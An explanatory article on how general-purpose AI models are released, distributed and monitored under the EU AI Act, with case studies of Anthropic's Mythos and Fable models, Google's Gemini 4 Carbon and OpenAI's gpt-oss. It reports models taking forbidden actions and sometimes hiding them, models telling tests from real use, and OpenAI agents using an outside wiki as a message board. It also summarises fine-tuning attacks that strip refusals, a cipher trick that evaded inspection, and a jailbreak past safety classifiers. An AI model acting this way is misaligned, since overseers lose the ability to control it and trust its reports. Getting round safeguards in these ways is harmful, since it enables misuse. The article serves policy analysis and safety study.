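# Releasing, distributing and monitoring general-purpose AI models: effects on systemic risk

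## What release, distribution and monitoring mean for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is a trained computer model that can do many different tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions, and that other companies can build into their products. Release is the developer's decision to let outsiders use the model. Distribution is how the model reaches them, which may be through a chat app, a connection for other software (an API), a cloud company's catalogue or a file to download. Monitoring means gathering information, after release, about what the model can do and what people do with it. These matter for public safety because a model that can help chemists with legitimate work can also help someone make a poison. The developer's choices about access largely determine how many people can use the model for either purpose and whether anyone notices misuse.

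Developers train a model on huge amounts of text, images or code. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts the material a little better. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, which changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions, and anyone who obtains the weights can fine-tune the model again for other purposes.

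Safeguards are measures that make harmful use less likely. Some are in the model's weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse questions about nerve agents. Others are outside the model, such as a filter that checks questions and answers, or an identity check on new accounts. Filters and account checks are easiest to enforce on a hosted model, which stays on computers that the provider or a partner controls. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the person running it decides whether to keep the filters and can also train the model to stop refusing.

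### From developer to end user

A California company that trains a model and offers it in the EU is a "provider" under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the Union for the first time. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can do this through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains the model. Using a model internally can also count, if the process it is used for is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union.

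The Californian company lets a cloud company host the model, which means the cloud company keeps a copy of the weights on its own servers and sells access to its own customers. Article 3 does not define a host. It defines a "distributor", but only as someone who supplies AI systems, which are finished products rather than bare models. The contract between host and provider therefore largely determines how much the host tells the provider about the model's use.

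A software firm in Lyon connects to the cloud copy and builds a tool that ranks job applications. Under the Act, the firm is a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into an AI system. A supermarket chain buys the tool and becomes its "deployer", the organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The recruiter who uses the tool is the end user. The applicant doesn't use the tool but may miss out on a job because of it.

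One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI develops models and also sells ChatGPT, and the definition of a downstream provider expressly includes a firm that builds on its own model. When the roles are split between companies, as in the Lyon example, each may lack information the other has. The Californian company may not know that its model ranks job applicants, and the supermarket may not know how the model was trained.

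### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies just described.

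Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition could stop covering a dangerous capability as stronger models appear, even while more people acquire it.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this definition too narrow. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system through connections between its parts, and a small bank can start such a breakdown. They argue that AI can fail in the same way. For example, many employers may rely on one biased model, or many institutions may run models with the same flaw. They also point to models built into large platforms, such as Grok, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on X. None of these failures requires a frontier model. They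 prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and lists the kinds of harm to assess.

The objection is strong for discrimination or mass error, where an older model in wide use can do more damage than a new one with few users. It is weaker for help with a biological weapon, because new dangers of that kind tend to appear first in the most capable models. That is a reason for a law to concentrate on them.

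### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as one with systemic risk. A model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

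Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, to train it. The count is cumulative and, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning before deployment. A common rule of thumb for conventional designs is six operations per weight for each word-piece of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion word-pieces of text would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while 20 trillion word-pieces would bring it to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. The Commission's indicator for being a general-purpose model at all is a hundred times lower, at 10^23. Compute is only a proxy for capability, but a developer can calculate it before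 anyone has tested the model.

Designation has broader criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that maintains an online guide to the Act, reproduces them from Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, which is another word for weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or estimates of cost, time or energy that stand in for it
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
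- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the internal market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end users

Reach is therefore a ground for designation, though the Commission has to weigh it with the other criteria. It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model on reach alone, because Recital 111 would treat a model as systemic for either its capabilities or its reach, whereas Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to frontier capabilities. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants reach to count for more. It has proposed a method for measuring how many people use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The number of registered users is a poor measure of reach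 for open-weight models, since people can run a downloaded copy without registering.

The compute threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's text of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not amend Article 51 or the definition of systemic risk. The Commission could raise the figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period.

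Many people have asked the Commission to change the threshold. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local firms. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

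Raising the compute threshold would reduce the number of models it covers, but it would not make compute a better indicator of danger. Hacker and colleagues point out that a compute test can miss a small model embedded in critical infrastructure and include a large one that few people use. If the threshold rises, more will depend on the Commission's willingness to designate models individually.

### Why release belongs in the risk assessment

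The Act's clearest statement on release is in its preamble. A recital creates no duty of its own, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. The recital lists factors that influence these risks, including "release and distribution strategies", the potential to remove guardrails, the model's autonomy, its access to tools, its security and the conditions of misuse.

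This implies that a model has no fixed level of risk that a laboratory could measure once. The same weights present a different risk when anyone can download them than when only fifty vetted researchers can query them. A provider that has tested only the model has therefore assessed only part of what the recital describes.

The EU's 2026 Omnibus prohibits certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images from 2 December 2026. Providers have to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Under recital 12, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example, as open source.

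### The Code of Practice and its four compulsory risks

The Act leaves most of the detail of risk assessment to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with industry and civil society. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including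 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other twelve were Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list was a little longer in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported some 26 companies among the first to sign. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all publish important open-weight models, are not on the list. They have the same legal duties and must show compliance by their own means.

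The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They say so in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, and warn that hundreds of models may exceed 10^25 operations within a few years.

Signatories have to search for any systemic risk that their model might pose, and the chapter treats release and distribution strategies as one possible source. Whatever the search turns up, they must always assess four risks:

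- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could make it much easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or could make an attack much worse. Accidents count as well.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
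- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** People could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through deception or through persuasion tailored to each target.

Release affects different systemic risks differently. One careless recipient of a model may be enough to cause a catastrophe with a pathogen, whereas manipulating a population usually requires reaching many people. A developer could also lose control of a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

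### Testing a model, monitoring a model, monitoring a product

People often run these activities together, and the law's vocabulary does not help, since it uses "post-market monitoring" for models and for products alike.

Testing before release shows a provider what a model can do under chosen conditions. Signatories of the Code carry out a full assessment at least before they place a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and start again. Lighter tests continue afterwards. But testers can try only what they think of, and according to recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

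Under the Code, the provider monitors a model from the day it places the model on the market until it retires it, to check whether the earlier assessment still holds. Monitoring covers every version of the model that contributes to the risk, including widely used versions and those with few safeguards, whichever products they end up in. Our Californian company, for instance, would want to know whether criminals had found a way round the model's refusals.

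Whoever supplies a product is responsible for monitoring it. For AI systems, Article 3(25) defines monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from their use to spot any need for immediate correction. The firm in Lyon would check whether its tool unfairly marks down older applicants. It has no reason to check whether someone in another country is using the same model to write malicious software. The model's provider would be looking for that malware, and could easily miss the unfair treatment of older applicants.

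The timetables for models and products also differ. The Act's model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For products, the Act requires a monitoring system only if it classes the product as high-risk, as it does with recruitment tools. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

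The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, supervises the Californian company's model, and a national authority supervises the Lyon firm's recruitment tool. If the Californian company had built the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both.

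## Levels of access, from internal use to public weights

A developer that has trained a model can keep it in-house, publish its weights for anyone to download, or choose a level of access in between. Most models pass through several levels. Staff use a model before any customer does, and a few customers often get it before the rest.

The practice of releasing a model in stages goes back to 2019, when OpenAI had built GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for fake news, spam and impersonation. In February OpenAI published the weights of a small version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the larger ones. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then the delay was less useful, because two recent graduates of Brown University,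 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replica of the full-size model in August, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI could have stopped the releases at any stage, but it couldn't have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

Irene Solaiman, who worked on that release at OpenAI, later set out a scale of six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let outsiders study and audit more of the system but leave the developer with less control over misuse. The table below divides the scale a little differently, with separate rows for fine-tuning through an API and for weights shared with partners, because safeguards work differently there than in ordinary hosted use.

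| Level | Who can use the model | What the provider can see | Which safeguards hold | What the provider can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff, and software agents working for them | Whatever it chooses to log | Staff rules and computer security; filters and refusals may be off | Access, but not a theft of the weights or an agent's effects on outside systems |
| Vetted partners | Organisations the provider has approved | Prompts and outputs, as far as the contract allows | Contract terms and identity checks; the provider may lift some filters on purpose | Access, but not what partners have already learned |
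| Staged API access | Successively larger groups | Prompts and outputs, from few enough users to study closely | Refusals, filters and usage limits | Access, and the next expansion |
| General access by app or API | Almost anyone with an account | Prompts and outputs, within privacy terms, mostly through automated review | Refusals, filters and account bans | Access, within hours |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Customers who supply training examples | The examples and the later use | Filters outside the model; trained refusals can weaken | The altered version, which stays on the provider's servers |
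| Weights shared with partners | Organisations that hold a copy, and their customers | What partners agree to report | Those the partner keeps running | Little, once a copy leaks |
| Public weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Downloads from its own page, and what users post in public | Only those each user chooses to keep | The official download page, but not existing copies |

### How control changes from level to level

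Staff at a developer may have access to a more dangerous model than any customer will get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, describes tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers need such a version to learn what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The company can log every use of it, but a dishonest employee or a thief who obtained it would face none of the usual safeguards.

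When developers give vetted partners access to a model, contracts provide much of the protection against misuse that filters provide elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page sets out the terms for organisations that want to use Google's models for cyber defence. Google checks an applicant's security history and ethical record. The partner may give access only to its own security teams and may not share or resell it. It must also track which employees use the model, and Google depends on it for that information. In return, the partner can use the model for tasks that a public filter might block, such as analysing malware or simulating an attack with the target's permission.

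With staged API access, a provider admits users in increasingly large groups. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to a waiting list in June 2020 and dropped the list in November 2021. At each step, the provider sees how a larger and less familiar group behaves and can stop expanding access. This has become more useful as laboratory tests have become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The EU's Code of Practice lists staged access among the safety measures a provider can take.

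Once a hosted model is open to the general public, its provider can no longer know each user individually. The provider can still change a filter for all users at once, which is the main advantage of hosting. Banning a single account is less effective because the user can often open another.

Fine-tuning through an API lets customers change a model's weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version and runs it on its own servers. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid the training behind refusals in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20. A provider can inspect the uploaded examples, but Halawi, Wei, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, evaded inspection by teaching GPT-4 a cipher and then supplying harmful examples written in it,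 so that each one looked innocuous. The resulting model followed harmful instructions in the cipher 99% of the time. Both models are long out of date, and providers have had time to add checks. The provider still holds the altered weights and can delete them.

That changes when a partner receives a copy of the model. Cloud companies that host a model under contract usually have strong reasons to guard it, but research institutions may guard it less well. Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. From then on, LLaMA was in practice an open-weight model, although Meta had never decided to release the weights publicly.

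### One Anthropic model at two levels

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that, largely because of the model's skill in cybersecurity, it would not make it generally available. In tests without human help, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. The same skill can help a software company repair its code or a criminal break into it. Anthropic therefore gave access to organisations that maintain important software and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity work. The *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*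 page.

Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to restrict access did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses for catastrophic risks. Under that framework, it had judged such risks to be still low. The restriction was discretionary, and a competitor with a similar model could have decided otherwise.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the next model in the series to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and to its existing partners as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic placed classifiers in front of Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. By Anthropic's early count, this happened in fewer than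 5% of sessions, though most questions on biology and chemistry went to the older model for the time being. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity classifiers for partners using Mythos 5. It also began to keep all traffic on both versions for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests.

The capability was no less dangerous than it had been in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in under three months Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguard sufficient to offering a public version. Its evidence was that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic released the model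 anyway, reasoning that it could make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. Evidence therefore guided the expansion, but Anthropic weighed that evidence while standing to earn from the release.

Anthropic has kept the two-level arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Access to the 5.2 versions is split the same way, and security teams and life scientists now apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes.

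### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Carbon

Google also began with defenders but widened access much faster. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and at first gave it only to some cyber defenders, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* listing. Moon (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*, described these first recipients as cybersecurity companies. Google planned to add trusted partners gradually through the Fairwind Program and to give everyone else access "as soon as possible". It also took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers.

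In thirteen days, a security team can scan its code and start writing patches, but a hospital or telephone company probably cannot test and install patches that others have written. The limited phase may still have helped Google find faults in its safeguards, which takes less time than fixing software worldwide.

### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn three days after its release. On the evening of 12 June 2026, according to the R Street Institute, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter that put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls and barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and the ban also covered the company's foreign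 employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had switched both models off for everyone.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. If that is right, the bypass added very little to what attackers could already do, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. In remarks reported by S&P Global, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau defended the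 government's assessment, saying the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model.

Commerce based the ban on an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Lawfare thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet it applied the ban to foreigners in general. It had also cited a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The larger difficulty is whether using a model counts as an "export". US rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, and handing over a model's weights would probably qualify. But someone who sends a prompt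 and gets an answer never sees the weights, and regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a user extract the technology gradually. However, the same rules exclude finished software from the provision on releases to foreigners in the US, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

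Anthropic and the government settled the matter by the end of June. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine programming. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department terminated the order on 30 June, according to the Digital Policy Alert tracker, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that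 the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Reactions at the time were mostly hostile to the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, collected several, including the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic after an earlier quarrel over military contracts. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus instead blamed Anthropic for advertising its product as a kind of weapon.

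The order tested how reversible hosted access is. In less than seven hours, Anthropic took a model away from what it described as hundreds of millions of people, which it could never have done if the weights had been published. But because Anthropic didn't know who its users were, it could exclude some of them only by excluding all of them, including hospitals and security teams. Better identity checks would allow a narrower withdrawal but leave users with somewhat less privacy.

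### What restricted access buys

The case for giving defenders access first depends on timing. If everyone gets a model that finds software flaws on the same day, an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while the defender has to find the flaws, write patches and get people to install them. A head start lets defenders do some of that work before attackers get the model. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, which is good evidence that defenders had useful work to do in that time. The number of those flaws patched by June, when Fable 5 came out, would be more informative. The independent developer Simon Willison, who was not given early access, still thought the arrangement was a fair trade-off, writing that the security risks were credible and that extra time for trusted teams was reasonable.

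One complaint is that companies decide who gets this advantage. Most of the named Glasswing partners are large American technology firms, several of which sell security products or compete with smaller firms that had no access. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes Fairwind's members as Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, and applicants are told to contact their Cloud account team. A small charity that maintains widely used free software may need the model more than a bank does. Anthropic set aside $4 million in donations for open-source security, and the later expansion to more than fifteen countries addresses part of the complaint. Governments also choose who gets access first, as Washington did in June when it restored Mythos 5 to US organisations before others. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen,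 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the model's launch.

Publishing the criteria for admission and allowing appeals against refusal would make the choice of who gets access fairer without giving up the head start. Anthropic's verification programmes are a step in that direction because organisations can apply to them, whereas the company drew up its list of partners itself.

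A second complaint is that restriction achieves little because others soon catch up, as Gokaslan and Cohen did with GPT-2. Recent gaps have been short. Less than seven months after Mythos Preview, Google had a model that it also thought defenders should see first. Anthropic's own cheaper models follow close behind its restricted ones. On CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattack skills, Anthropic reports 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Such a restriction is therefore worth roughly what defenders can do in a few months, which could still be a great deal if they fix the software that most people depend on. It will be worth much less against biological threats, because no one can protect a whole population that quickly, and keeping the filters on matters more there than who gets access first.

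### Keeping the strongest models in-house

When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that without further progress its methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced models. A developer of such a model might withhold it from partners as well as from the public.

Keeping a model in-house removes the largest group of people who might misuse it and makes it much harder for competitors to distill. It does little to reduce the risk of losing control of the model, because its developers are the people most likely to give it wide permissions, access to valuable code and plenty of computing power. They also have a commercial reason to start using it quickly, above all to build the next model.

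The history of Mythos Preview gives a rare view of internal use. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to review its behaviour for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use, which it had never done before. The review went well, and staff got access on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. With further use, Anthropic found problems that a single day of review could hardly have revealed in full. Some were in its own safety processes. For instance, it discovered late that it had risked underestimating what its models could do and overestimating how far it could rely on monitoring their written reasoning. It also saw rare cases of models taking actions they clearly weren't allowed to take and, even more rarely, apparently hiding them. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

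Outsiders know these things because Anthropic chose to publish them, for a model it was about to share with partners. A developer has less reason to publish anything about a model it only uses internally, but such a model can still cause harm outside the company. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its own agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and Cornelißen cites a report that the company's leaders had known about this for weeks.

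An internal-only policy would therefore need some outside scrutiny to be safer than a careful limited release. For example, a government institute could test the model before staff use it widely, and the developer could report incidents as if the model were on the market. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the EU, internal use only sometimes counts as placing a model on the market, so a laboratory that kept its best model purely for its own research might never be legally required to monitor it.

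## What publishing the weights changes

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. It also gives up control over the filters around the model and the safety training inside it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can include a filter, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable it. A hospital or a bank would probably keep it on. The developer also stops receiving users' prompts, so it can't see misuse when it happens.

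A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but further training can remove them cheaply and leave the model's knowledge and skills almost intact. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already published thousands of text models altered to stop refusing, and altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless data.

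The size of the best open models offers some protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But once one skilled team has retrained a model, it can post the altered version for people who could not have made it themselves.

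Finally, a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and anyone who was exploiting the fault will keep the old one.

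### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Attackers can alter an open-weight model, so testing only the released version doesn't show what they could do with it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not have built one like it from scratch.

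OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate on them close to 0% and left its general ability intact. Then they trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions. They compared the results with three open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

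The biology training partly worked. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking training helped very little. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from weak general competence, such as giving up too early or misusing a tool.

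According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before publishing the weights whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company's internal safety advisers reviewed the results on the first question and concluded that the model did not reach High. On the second, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests.

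This was a much more demanding test than counting refusals, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported anything like it before release. But the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try to restore the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a real attacker might have got further. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. The tests measured answers to questions about laboratory work, and nobody checked whether the model helped a novice in an actual laboratory.

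### Leaving the knowledge out

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on the same general data but with different amounts of biology removed. A first filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main training phase. A milder version passed some of them to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

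The researchers measured "proxy" knowledge rather than using real weapons information. Proxy knowledge consists of facts from virology and related fields that are harmless in themselves but tend to go with dangerous expertise. On questions that didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects. They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million word-pieces of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid some of those later safeguards but gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

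The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which someone could rent for roughly $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage a hundred training steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They place more hope in the scarcity of good training material, since the benchmark and texts they used had cost over $200,000 to produce and a dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

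A more basic weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied to it, as one did when the researchers gave it a scientific abstract containing the answer. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous topics, blocked this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text. An attacker who can find the hazardous text could also read it without the model's help, so the danger depends on how much a model adds by explaining and combining what it finds. The models in the study were also small, had no training as chatbots and answered only test questions, so the study doesn't show whether a leading model would work out the missing knowledge from the chemistry and biology it still has.

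The results don't carry over to every kind of harm either. Producing toxic language takes no special knowledge, and removing toxic text from training data hasn't reliably made models resistant to it. In cybersecurity, the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders, so a model without knowledge of software flaws couldn't help repair them. Partial filtering may achieve little even in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with a hosted model that had no such reduction.

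### Tamper resistance in 2026

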